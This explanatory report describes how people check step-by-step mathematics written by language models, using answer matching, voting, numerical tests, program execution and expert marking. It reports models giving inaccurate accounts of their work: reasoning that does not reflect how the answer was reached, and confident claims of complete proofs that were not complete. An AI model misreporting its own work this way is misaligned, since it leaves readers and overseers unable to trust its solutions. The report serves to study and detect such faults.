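# Checking Step-by-Step Mathematics Written by Language Models

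## What a worked solution is, and three questions to ask of it

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. Given a mathematical problem, it usually produces a written solution, which is a series of steps in words and symbols that ends in an answer. Students read these solutions to learn a method, and mathematicians now read them for new results. Both have to decide how far to trust a solution, which involves three questions. Is the answer right? Is each step valid, meaning that it follows from what the problem gives or from something already established? And is the solution faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer?

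Language models have become much better at mathematics since 2023, when users may have seen them botch multiplication. In July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest that demands full proofs, as Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. A year earlier, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had scored 35. Huawei announced full marks too, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. At least one AI system gave an essentially correct answer to six or seven of ten research problems in another test, but Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* also describes "copious amounts of garbage" that experts had to sift. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved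 the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Models still produce wrong solutions, but the mathematics is often so advanced that few readers can spot the errors unaided.

### A short solution with one false step

A school problem is enough to show the difficulty. Solve √(x + 3) = x − 3. Suppose that a model returns this:

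- (S1) Square both sides: x + 3 = x² − 6x + 9.
- (S2) So (x − 1)(x − 6) = 0.
- (S3) So x = 1 or x = 6.
- (S4) The larger root is always the valid one, so x = 6.

The answer is right, since both sides equal 3 when x = 6. Steps S1 to S3 are valid. S4 is false.

Squaring loses information about signs. A square root is never negative, so a solution must make x − 3 zero or positive. The candidate x = 1 fails because it makes the left side 2 and the right side −2. The last step should be to test both candidates in the original equation, but S4 replaces that test with a rule that no theorem supports.

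If the problem were √(x + 3) = 3 − x instead, squaring would give the same quadratic and the same two candidates. But the right-hand side must be non-negative, so x can be at most 3. The solution is therefore x = 1, and the rule in S4 wrongly gives 6.

The rule picks the right root for every equation of the form √(x + a) = x − c with a + c positive. After squaring, the difference (x − c)² − (x + a) is negative at x = c, so one root lies below c and the other above it, and only the larger root makes x − c positive. Testing the rule on twenty more problems like the original would therefore give twenty right answers and fail to reveal the flaw. A single test on the twin, whose right-hand side is reversed, would reveal it.

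### How a model writes, and why steps help it

A model produces such a solution one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a symbol. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure formally. In its formal definition, the model uses the sequence so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program adds the most probable token to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Many deployed systems instead choose the token at random, weighted by these probabilities, which is one reason the same problem can get two different solutions.

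This loop has no separate stage that checks whether S4 is true. Any checking has to happen while the model computes the next token, or in further text that it writes.

Each run passes through a fixed number of layers, called the depth, which limits how many operations the model can carry out in sequence before it produces a token. Writing out intermediate steps before the answer, known as a chain of thought, lifts this limit because each run can use the tokens produced by earlier runs. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) describes each token in the chain as a form of memory. It finds that a chain adds little power if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but substantially more if it grows in proportion to the input.

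Li and colleagues make the argument exact using circuit complexity, the study of how many simple logic gates a computation needs and how deeply they must be stacked. They consider a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with fixed depth and fixed numerical precision. If it must answer immediately, it can compute only functions in the class AC⁰, which shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute. If it can first write T intermediate tokens, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can, provided that the list of numbers representing each token grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The theorem concerns what some setting of the model's internal numbers could compute, but training may not find that setting. They therefore also trained transformers on tasks such as repeated squaring, where each step needs the previous result. The models needed little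 depth when they wrote out intermediate steps, but otherwise needed great depth or failed.

Writing out steps greatly improves scores on ordinary mathematics tests. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) gave three small models from 2024 the same 800 problems from each of several tests, with either an output limit of 32 or 64 tokens or a chain of thought of up to 2,048 tokens. On GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, one model's score rose from 23.1% to 91.1%. Across both mathematics tests and all three models, the gain was between 54 and 68 percentage points. On two multiple-choice tests that rely on stored knowledge, it was never more than 4.6 points. The models are old and had no hidden reasoning phase, so the numbers do not carry over to current systems. Kurtulush also cites a 2021 experiment with the same pattern, in which a model trained to give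 only answers got 5.2% of problems right, against 20.6% with steps.

Writing out steps can help a model even when the steps are not a sound argument. Li and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which researchers showed models example solutions containing incorrect reasoning, and writing steps still helped.

### The trace, its summary and the written solution

Most leading models now write a reasoning trace, in which they can try approaches and abandon them, before they write the solution for the reader. The trace is one kind of chain of thought, and the steps of a written solution can be another if the model writes them without a trace first.

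The model generates both the working and the final answer in the same token-by-token loop. The essay *what is reasoning* shows this with gpt-oss, a downloadable model from OpenAI. Special marker tokens separate the working from the answer, and a small program routes the two into different streams. The two can differ greatly in length. *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide for software developers, puts the working at anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. In its sample record, 1,024 of a reply's 1,186 tokens are reasoning, and the reader gets the other 162.

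Readers seldom see the trace. OpenAI hides the raw text from users of its hosted models and offers an optional summary. For its downloadable models, its guide *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to display the full text. The practice of hiding the trace began with OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. Willison objected to it at the time in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* and noted that competitive advantage was among the company's reasons. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw trace. Users can request a summary, which a different model writes, but current Claude models show none by default.

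The same guide shows the layers in a sample that finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary consists of three divisions with remainder (1071 = 2·462 + 147, then 462 = 3·147 + 21, then 147 = 7·21 + 0) and the result, 21. The written solution follows, with a heading and an explanation of the Euclidean algorithm. The user receives the trace behind both only in encrypted form.

A summary is poor evidence about either the mathematics or the process. A false line in it may be the summarising model's mistake, and it may leave out an approach that the model that solved the problem tried and dropped. When a model has written a trace, it has done most of the work before it writes the solution, so it may have settled on x = 6 long before it wrote S1.

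### Why one yes does not settle the other questions

In the running example, the final answer, 6, is right even though S4 is false. Markers have found the same combination in solutions to much harder problems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 455 problems from olympiad shortlists. Among solutions with the right final answer, 12.5% of those by OpenAI's o1 were fully correct, compared with 14.3% for o3-mini and none for DeepSeek R1. These models are much weaker than the ones that now score full marks, so the figures don't estimate today's error rate. They do show that a marker who checks only the final answer can be badly misled.

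Valid steps can also end in a wrong answer. If the solution stopped at S3, its answer would be "x = 1 or x = 6". Each line would still follow from the one before, and together they would prove that any x satisfying the equation is 1 or 6. But they would not prove that both numbers satisfy it, which the answer also requires, and 1 does not.

*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) includes a cruder case, a model's solution to a word problem about two daughters planting flowers. The steps lead correctly to 5 flowers each, but the solution ends with "Final Answer: 6". *Beg to Differ* (2025) classifies solutions by whether the answer is correct and whether the reasoning supports it, and this one would count as an incorrect answer that the reasoning does not support. Support is a weaker requirement than validity, though, since S4 does support x =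 6 for a reader who accepts S4.

Valid steps guarantee a correct answer only if they start from a correct reading of the problem and reach the statement it asks for. A complete proof does both, but many worked solutions fail to do one or the other.

Faithfulness is harder to judge, because we can't tell from the written solution alone how the model reached its answer. S4 could have come about in three ways. The model may have relied on the larger-root rule, in which case S4 is faithful but invalid. It may have substituted both candidates in its reasoning trace, rejected 1 for the right reason, and then written down the rule anyway. Or the problem may have been in its training data, so that the model produced 6 from something like memory and built the steps around it. The four written lines would be the same in all three cases. Correcting S4 would not establish faithfulness either, because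 a model that had recalled the answer could still write a flawless check of both roots, and the solution would then be right and valid but unfaithful.

Sometimes the mismatch is visible in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues) describes a solution in which the model writes the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then a few lines later adds up the sides using 13 without noting the correction. If the legs are 5 and 12, the written value would give a perimeter of 33 instead of 30. The right total must have come from some computation that the steps leave out.

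Researchers define "faithful" differently. Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful only if it is procedurally correct and reflects the model's decision process. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a test set for detecting unfaithful chains of thought, requires only that the text reflect the model's real reasoning, even if that reasoning is flawed. This report uses the second definition because it is better for checking mathematics. Under the first, a marker who found S4 false would have to call the account unfaithful without knowing anything about how the model worked. The distinction matters in practice because models often settle on an answer and then go on writing plausible steps, according to *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026).

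### Errors and gaps

A defective step may contain an error or a gap. An error is a false claim or an inference that does not follow. A gap is a true claim that the solution does not justify. S4 contains an error. If the last step had read "x = 1 does not work, so x = 6", the solution would have a gap, because that is true but the solution does not show why.

Adding one line to show that x = 1 gives 2 on the left and −2 on the right closes the gap without changing any other line. S4 has to be removed, because its rule is false and no added line can fix that.

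How much a solution may leave out depends on its reader. S2 skips the step of collecting the terms of S1 into x² − 7x + 6 = 0 before factoring. Many teachers would object to that omission in a first course on quadratics, but few would in an advanced class. A solution can also leave out all of the work. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined models' visible reasoning on counting problems. Of 80 correct answers to problems above the models' capacity, 30 came with no worked counting.

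A marker also has to know that a claim is true before calling its missing proof a gap. Checking x = 1 takes one substitution. In an olympiad proof, a sentence beginning "it is easy to see that" may hide most of the difficulty, and the marker can't tell whether it is a gap or an error until somebody supplies the missing argument.

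## Checking the answer and the calculations by computer

Answer-only grading, the check that takes the least work, compares the model's final answer with one already known to be right and ignores the steps. A program can grade thousands of solutions this way in minutes, which makes the method attractive for large tests.

### Comparing the answer with a reference

The program first has to find the answer in the text. Test designers usually tell the model to put it in a marked place, such as a box or a pair of tags, and the program copies what is there. If the mark is missing, some programs take the last number in the text. If the running solution had stopped at S3, with "x = 1 or x = 6", this method would have returned 6 and marked a wrong answer correct. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method alone can change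 scores on MATH, a collection of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

The program then compares the extracted answer with the reference. A string match passes an answer only if the characters are the same, so it rejects 0.5 when the reference is 1/2. A symbolic comparison uses a computer algebra system (software that manipulates formulas) to check whether the difference between the two answers simplifies to zero, so it can match 1/√2 with √2/2. Both methods often fail on "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours", so some researchers show the two answers to a language model and ask whether they agree.

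Checkers built on fixed rules often reject correct answers, though they seldom accept wrong ones. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three such checkers on solutions to problems from four collections. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on one difficult collection.

Checkers reject many answers for reasons unrelated to mathematics. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, so every rejection was a mistake. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one checker's failures, and it would accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop. These rates don't measure the error in a model's score, because models produce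 some of these variants more often than others. *TinyV* (2025) examined real model outputs and traced wrong rejections mainly to ordinary words in the answer or the reference.

One of Xin's four checkers also passed some wrong solutions (false acceptances). An answer to a counting problem is wrong if it is off by one, but this checker tolerated a relative error of one part in 10,000. It therefore accepted every answer that was off by one if the reference answer was at least 10,000, and rejected it otherwise.

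Language models tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a test by Cai and colleagues on 500 MATH problems, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. One remedy is to run the rules first and use a model to check only the answers the rules reject. When Huang and colleagues did this, the share of right answers accepted rose by about three percentage points, and more than 98% of accepted answers were still right. All of these methods depend on the answer key, which may contain errors.

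### Checking an answer without a reference

A reader with a new problem has no answer key, but can often check a model's answer by substituting it into the problem. For example, x = 6 satisfies √(x + 3) = x − 3. But substitution does not show whether there are other solutions, so a model that gave only one root of x² − 7x + 6 = 0 would pass. When a problem asks for the largest possible value of something, substitution can show that a value is attainable but not that nothing exceeds it.

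Solving the problem again by another method can reveal missing solutions. Let u = √(x + 3), which is never negative. Then x = u² − 3, and the equation becomes u = u² − 6, or (u − 3)(u + 2) = 0. Only u = 3 is possible, so x = 6 is the only solution. This confirms the answer but doesn't reveal the error in S4, which is right to discard x = 1 (the value given by u = −2) but does so for a bad reason.

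A model can also check its answer by working backwards. In *Cognitive Loop of Thought* (Zhang, Xiong and Zhou, 2026), the model treats its answer as known and one of the given conditions as unknown, then tries to recover that condition. In the running example, √(6 + 3) = 6 − c gives c = 3, which matches the problem, so the solution passes again. The full method, which also splits a problem into parts, scored 94.6% on GSM8K with the older model gpt-4o-mini, compared with 92.0% for a majority vote over five attempts. On harder problems from MATH, it had no advantage, scoring 80.7% compared with 81.0% for the vote.

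### Majority votes and shared mistakes

In a majority vote, a model solves the same problem several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and a program returns the most common answer. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) reports that an early model scored 63.1% on GSM8K with one attempt and 78.0% with a vote over 40 attempts.

Voting works well when the attempts fail independently. Suppose each attempt is right with probability 0.7 and all wrong attempts give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. At least two of three independent attempts are right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. With five attempts, the majority is right with probability about 0.837.

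But attempts by one model share its training, and they often misread the problem in the same way. *Odds Law* (2026) states the consequence as a theorem. Let C be everything the attempts have in common, and let p(C) be the probability that an attempt is right given C. As the number of attempts grows, the probability of a wrong majority approaches the probability that p(C) is below one half.

For example, suppose 80% of the problems on a test are easy, and a model has a 95% chance of solving each easy problem and a 20% chance of solving each of the rest. A single attempt is then right 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 80% of the time. With very many attempts, the vote is almost always right on the easy problems and, if the wrong attempts agree, almost always wrong on the rest. The vote is therefore right about 80% of the time, the same as a single attempt.

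*Odds Law* also estimates how many independent attempts a correlated set is worth. If γ is the correlation between attempts, n attempts are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones. With γ = 0.2, forty attempts are worth about 4.5 independent ones, and adding more attempts never raises this above five.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often wrong answers coincide. The experiment used two Qwen3 models that can run with or without a reasoning trace, so each model could be compared with itself. Each model attempted every problem in five test sets eight times in each mode. On 500 MATH problems, two wrong answers from the smaller model to the same problem matched with probability 0.38 without a trace and 0.51 with one. The probability was higher with a trace for both models on all five test sets. The models also made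 fewer mistakes with a trace, and the two effects roughly cancelled. On the MATH problems, voting over eight attempts closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, with or without a trace.

A program can also interrupt a model several times during a single attempt and record its current answer each time. Agreement among these answers is even weaker evidence that the answer is correct because, as *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) points out, they share most of their history. It shows only that the answer stayed the same along one line of reasoning.

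A vote among several attempts would not expose S4 either, because attempts that rely on the larger-root rule give 6, the same answer as attempts that test both candidates properly.

### Testing single calculations

A program can also check the lines of a solution by recomputing the arithmetic, and a computer algebra system can check the algebra. In the running example, it confirms that (x − 3)² expands to x² − 6x + 9, as S1 requires. Subtracting x + 3 gives x² − 7x + 6, which matches the product in S2, and the roots of that product are 1 and 6, as S3 states. The false part of S4 is a general rule in words, so there is no calculation to repeat. Software that picks out "x = 6" and substitutes it will accept the line.

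To catch S4, a checker has to search for a counterexample to its rule. A program could generate many equations with a square root on one side, square them and test both candidates in the original. It would soon find a counterexample like the twin, √(x + 3) = 3 − x, but it would never find one if it generated only equations of the form √(x + a) = x − c with a + c positive.

Models can propose counterexamples for a program to check. In a case from *ClaimScope* (2026), a model tried to refute a proposed formula for a value updated over several steps. Its first attempt specified two steps but supplied the input for only one, and the checker reported the mismatch. After the model added the missing input, carrying out the two updates gave 7 but the formula gave 10, which refuted the formula.

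One counterexample refutes a general claim, but passing many tests usually doesn't prove it. For polynomial identities, we can calculate how likely a false claim is to pass the tests. Suppose a solution contains the false claim that two polynomials in x, each of degree at most d, are equal for every x. Their difference h is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d. Each root r of h contributes a factor (x − r), and more than d such factors would give h a degree above d, so h has at most d roots.

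Suppose we pick x uniformly at random from a finite set S of numbers. The false identity passes only if x is a root of h, and S contains at most d roots. The probability of passing is therefore at most d/|S|, where |S| is the size of the set. With d = 10 and |S| = 1000, this bound is 1%. The probability that the false identity passes three independent tests is at most 0.01³, or one in a million.

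Suppose S2 had contained a sign error and read (x − 1)(x + 6) = 0. Its left side would differ from x² − 7x + 6 by 12x − 12, which is zero only at x = 1, so a test at any other value would find the error. Agreement at d + 1 different values would prove an identity in one variable, because a nonzero h cannot have that many roots.

The same bound holds for several variables if d is the total degree. This is the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. Write h as a polynomial in one of its variables, x, and let k be the highest power of x that appears. The coefficient of that power is a nonzero polynomial in the other variables, of degree at most d − k. Random values make it zero with probability at most (d − k)/|S|, by the same argument with one variable fewer. If it is not zero, h becomes a polynomial of degree k in x, and a random x is a root with probability at most k/|S|. The two bounds add up to d/|S|.

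The bound assumes exact arithmetic and applies only to polynomials. The claim √(x²) = x is false for every negative x, but a program that samples only positive numbers will always accept it.

### Checking claims while the model is still reasoning

In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) apply numerical tests while a model is still working. Their program scans the text for completed equations and splits chains such as a = b = c into pairs. It then evaluates both sides, substituting sampled values for any variables. If the results disagree, it deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty step, adds a note with the two values and lets the model continue, at most three times per problem.

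In the experiment, published in November 2026, three models with downloadable weights each attempted 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems five times. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for the strongest model, from 45.2% to 48.2% for the second and from 23.4% to 24.8% for the weakest. The models wrote 6% to 7% more tokens, and each check took about 25 milliseconds of CPU time.

Depending on the model, the program found a failed claim in 22% to 72% of the answers that were wrong without intervention. Of those flagged answers, between 21% and 51% became right when the program intervened. The program also flagged more than half of the strongest model's answers, although only about 38% were wrong without its help, so at least 15% of that model's answers were flagged but right. Some of these flags may mark slips that the model later corrected, and others may be false alarms.

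The program can raise false alarms because it tests each equation without its context. An equation may hold only under the problem's assumptions, or it may be a condition to solve rather than an identity. The program skips equations with a lone symbol on one side, such as "x = 6", and equations whose two sides contain different symbols, such as "(x − 1)(x − 6) = 0". But it would test S1, x + 3 = x² − 6x + 9, because x appears on both sides. At x = 2, the sides equal 5 and 1. The program would probably interrupt the model at this valid step and then miss the false rule in S4.

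Elimelech and colleagues also list errors that their method cannot catch, including misread problems, poor strategies and correct calculations from a false premise. The method misses errors in prose too, and some expressions are too hard to extract or evaluate in time.

### Letting a program carry out the steps

A different approach is to have the model write a program and a computer run it to get the answer. In Lyu and colleagues' Faithful CoT, the model breaks the problem into smaller questions in English and writes code after each one. A solver then runs the code. For word problems, the solver is an ordinary Python interpreter.

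In one example from Lyu and colleagues, a woman makes a three-egg omelette every morning, and the model must work out how many dozens of eggs she eats in four weeks. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model multiplied 21 eggs a week by 4 and answered 84, without dividing by 12. With the new design, it wrote code that included the division, and the interpreter returned 7. On GSM8K, the design raised the score for single attempts from 63.1% to 72.1%. When Lyu and colleagues removed the interpreter and had the model state the result itself, the score fell by 50.8 points.

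The answer comes from running the code, so the code is a faithful account of the second stage. Lyu and colleagues call the first stage "still opaque". The code does not show why the model chose those smaller questions or read the problem as it did. The English comments are even weaker evidence, because the solver ignores them and the code need not match them.

Most of the remaining mistakes came from the translation. Lyu and colleagues examined 100 wrong answers on GSM8K and found a wrong subquestion in 49, wrong code in 24 and a misunderstanding of the problem's wording in 12. *Logic-LM* (2023), a similar system for logic problems, likewise guarantees correct reasoning only if the model formulates the problem correctly. Having two models translate independently helps, but *HyperLogic* (2026) warns that both may misread the text in the same way.

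A program can also run without error while applying a false rule. A program for the running example could find the roots 1 and 6 and then return the larger one. The interpreter would print 6, and the code would show where the answer came from, including the false rule.

### How often right answers rest on wrong steps

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, measured this for long calculations. They gave 15 models procedures of 5 to 95 steps, in which each step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values. A program checked every intermediate value a model wrote. It counted a step as correct if the value followed from the model's own earlier values to within 0.1%, so that one slip did not make every later step count as wrong.

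Of the ten models that showed their steps in at least half of their outputs, seven gave a right answer with a wrong or missing step in 12% to 20% of all examples. Among only the examples with right answers, the share was roughly 29% to 41%. For the two largest models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5, it was only about 2%, but Panda and colleagues had stored outputs for just a fraction of the tests.

A wrong step doesn't always affect the answer. In one sample procedure, for example, the model computes a value called S6 that no later step uses. Some errors are only rounding errors. For one model, the average share of steps completed before the first error rose from 51.7% to 85.1% when the tolerance increased from 0.1% to 1%.

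The gap between reaching the right answer and giving a sound argument is much wider in problems that call for proof. For the test set IneqMath, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, had olympiad medallists write 200 new inequality problems. Each asks for the best possible constant or the correct sign between two expressions, so a program can grade the answer. One language model, acting as a judge, compared the answer with the reference. Four other judges looked for specific faults: a general conclusion drawn from a few examples, a logical gap, a careless approximation and a miscalculation. A solution counted as correct only if it passed all five checks.

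Across 29 models, the average score fell from 43.0% for answers alone to 5.0% for whole solutions. Grok 3 mini fell from 71.5% to 6.0%, while o3, the best on whole solutions, fell from 37.0% to 21.0%. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, and a limit on output length lowered some of their scores. With a higher limit, o3 reached about 31% on whole solutions.

The judge models were imperfect too. On 80 solutions, the judge for answers agreed almost perfectly with human markers. Three of the others agreed with them 91% to 96% of the time, but the judge for miscalculations did so only 71% of the time. Some of the drop may therefore be false rejections. Some of it reflects missing justification, a lesser fault than a false step. On average, 85.0% of solutions failed the test for logical gaps and 59.7% generalised from examples, but only 6.8% failed the test for miscalculation, so software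 that recomputed every number would have found few of these faults.

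## How experts mark a full solution

Software that checks the numbers in a solution will miss a logical gap or an unsupported generalisation, so someone has to read the whole argument. Olympiad markers and journal referees have long done this for human authors, and researchers now use both marking and refereeing to check solutions written by language models.

### Preparing to mark

Markers first need a standard of rigour, an agreement on what a solution must prove and what it may assume or cite. Without one, two careful markers can mark the same omitted step differently. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the six proof problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each of the four markers had been on a national olympiad team or had reached the final stage of selection for one. Before marking, they practised on three problems from the previous year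 and cleared up misunderstandings.

The markers then write a scheme that sets out how many points each part of a solution earns. For √(x + 3) = x − 3, a seven-point scheme might give two points for reaching the quadratic, one for the candidates 1 and 6, three for showing which candidate satisfies the original equation and one for the answer. The running solution would earn four points, because S4 shows nothing. A stricter scheme might allow at most two points to any solution that rejects a candidate for a false reason. Both schemes are defensible, but the markers have to choose one before they read the solutions, or they may fit the scheme to a solution they like. *PACE* (2026), which describes an AI system for research mathematics, follows this rule by having its schemes drafted from the question and the permitted background, without access to the candidate proofs.

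A scheme also has to allow for methods that its author did not foresee. The substitution u = √(x + 3) solves the equation without listing x = 1 as a candidate, so a marker who applied the seven-point scheme literally would take points off a correct solution. *PACE* gives full marks to any valid method. Petrov and colleagues had no official solutions, so they built their schemes from solutions on a problem-solving forum that the markers had first checked. When a model used a different method, the markers awarded points where they thought its solution deserved them.

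Markers should not know who wrote a solution, since they may read a famous model's proof more generously. Petrov and colleagues removed the names and reasoning traces and gave every solution the same format. But they added five of their eleven models after the first round of marking, and the markers had some idea whose solutions they were reading. The four highest scores all came from these five. Their lead is probably too large for favouritism to explain, but full blinding would have ruled favouritism out.

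At least two people then mark each solution independently, and somebody has to settle their disagreements. Petrov and colleagues averaged the marks, which works well when the differences are small. But if one marker gives 7 and the other gives 0, they probably disagree about whether a crucial step is valid, and 3.5 is the wrong mark whichever is right. The markers need to check that step again. At a journal, an editor reads the referees' reports and decides.

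### Points and verdicts

Olympiad markers score each solution from 0 to 7, while journal referees recommend whether to accept, revise or reject a paper. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems, used the journal approach for its second batch of problems in June 2026. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and rejection. The first two count as a pass. The table approximately matches the four verdicts to the 0–7 scale that *PACE* uses for research problems.

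| Score in *PACE* | What the solution achieves | Nearest First Proof verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | A complete and correct resolution | Essentially flawless |
| 5–6 | The core result, with local gaps that can be repaired | Minor revisions |
| 3–4 | A substantial partial result, with an essential part missing | Major revisions or rejection |
| 1–2 | A few correct observations | Rejection |
| 0 | Nothing that addresses the task | Rejection |

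Points measure what a solution has achieved and verdicts measure how much work remains, so the two can differ when a solution is openly partial. On a geometry problem in the second batch, one system's solution went beyond the existing literature and made clear that it had not proved the main result. The referees rejected this solution, although it would earn some points on the 0–7 scale.

A solution passes if it needs at most minor revisions, so the editors gave referees a test for telling minor revisions from major ones. A referee who found an error or gap had to ask whether a mathematician in the field could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction. If so, the solution needed only minor revisions.

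The running solution would pass that test. A referee wants to know whether the answer is right, and none would ask to see the substitution, because anyone who knows the subject can delete S4 and substitute both candidates. A teacher might still take off most of the marks, because the exercise is meant to teach students to test the candidates, and the teacher wants to know whether the writer understands why the answer is right.

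Even a partial answer can pass if the question is open-ended. One problem in the second batch concerned several biased coins, each landing heads with probability p, with weights that add up to 1. The task was to find every p for which the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. The two mathematicians who set the problem had a proof only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and suspected that the full answer might be as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. One system proved it for p = 1/k for every positive whole number k and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. All three referees recommended minor revisions, although the system had not settled every value of p.

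### The 2025 USA olympiad and after

Each of the eleven models in *Proof or Bluff?* attempted all six problems four times, which gave the markers 264 solutions. The best model, an updated DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven models averaged 2 points or less, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. Yet *MathArena* (2025), a paper from an evaluation project at ETH Zurich, reports that the leading models of the time often beat the top 1% of human participants on contests that ask only for final answers.

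The markers recorded the first serious fault in each solution and sorted them into four classes: flawed logic, unproved or false assumptions, a hopeless strategy, and errors in algebra or arithmetic. S4 would probably count as a false assumption. Flawed logic was the most common class. Models often dismissed a crucial step as trivial, and some checked a pattern for small numbers and then asserted it for all numbers. A model often tried the same wrong strategy in all four attempts. Most models calculated well, which fits the low rate of miscalculation that Sheng and colleagues found in inequality proofs.

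One fault came from putting final answers in a box. Problem 5 asked for all positive integers k that make a certain expression an integer for every n. QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfies the condition, but then boxed only the number 2. Petrov and colleagues blame training methods that reward a model for a final answer that a program can extract.

Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, except in two attempts where o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution. A reader therefore learned almost nothing from a model's claim that its proof was complete.

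These scores are now out of date. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that the models that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 solved, in a single attempt, all three of the olympiad's problems at difficulty 7 on Epoch's scale. At the 2026 USA olympiad, GPT-5.4 scored 40 points out of 42 (95.24%), according to Enterprise DNA's report of MathArena's results. A jury of three language models marked those solutions, so this score is not strictly comparable with marks from human experts.

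Good results have also become cheap. The software company Cline ran eight models on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and had the proofs marked blind. Its article *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that a small downloadable model scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff, in a run that cost 12 cents.

### First Proof's research problems

Olympiad problems have short solutions that many people can check, but research problems may have only a few qualified readers, and a correct proof may look nothing like the one the author had in mind. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published a first batch of ten questions from their own research in February. Each had a proof of roughly five pages or less that had never appeared online. Anyone could try the questions for a week before the answers came out, and there was no formal marking scheme.

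Five of OpenAI's proofs and six of Google DeepMind's appeared to be correct, though experts disagreed about one of Google's, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Models cited real results as if they were stronger than they are, and made mistakes deep in long calculations. Such errors are hard to find because the surrounding text is fluent. Abouzaid told the magazine that a person who understood the terms would be unlikely to make them.

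For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited referees. Nature describes this round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal marking by mathematicians. Contributors supplied ten unpublished problems with proofs of at most eight pages. Each system had 24 hours to write solutions of up to 12 pages each, without human help.

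One entrant was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call one or more models many times to draft, check and revise a solution. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and only the editors knew which was which. Two or three specialists from a pool of 30 read each solution. They could ask one another to clarify the mathematics but had to reach their own judgements. The editors then turned their reports into one verdict per solution, and the totals below count those verdicts.

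| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, covering seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because errors on OpenAI's servers left it without a solution to one problem. Technical faults also disrupted Momus, so it may be capable of more than its results show. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed five problems at about $23 per pass, while ProofCouncil passed six at about $531 per pass.

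The problem ProofCouncil solved best asked whether a quantity described by an equation with random noise can settle into more than one long-run statistical pattern. The three mathematicians who set the problem needed four to five weeks to prove that the quantity cannot. Abouzaid and colleagues report that ProofCouncil found a different proof with a stronger intermediate result, and that all three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

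### What the referees found wrong

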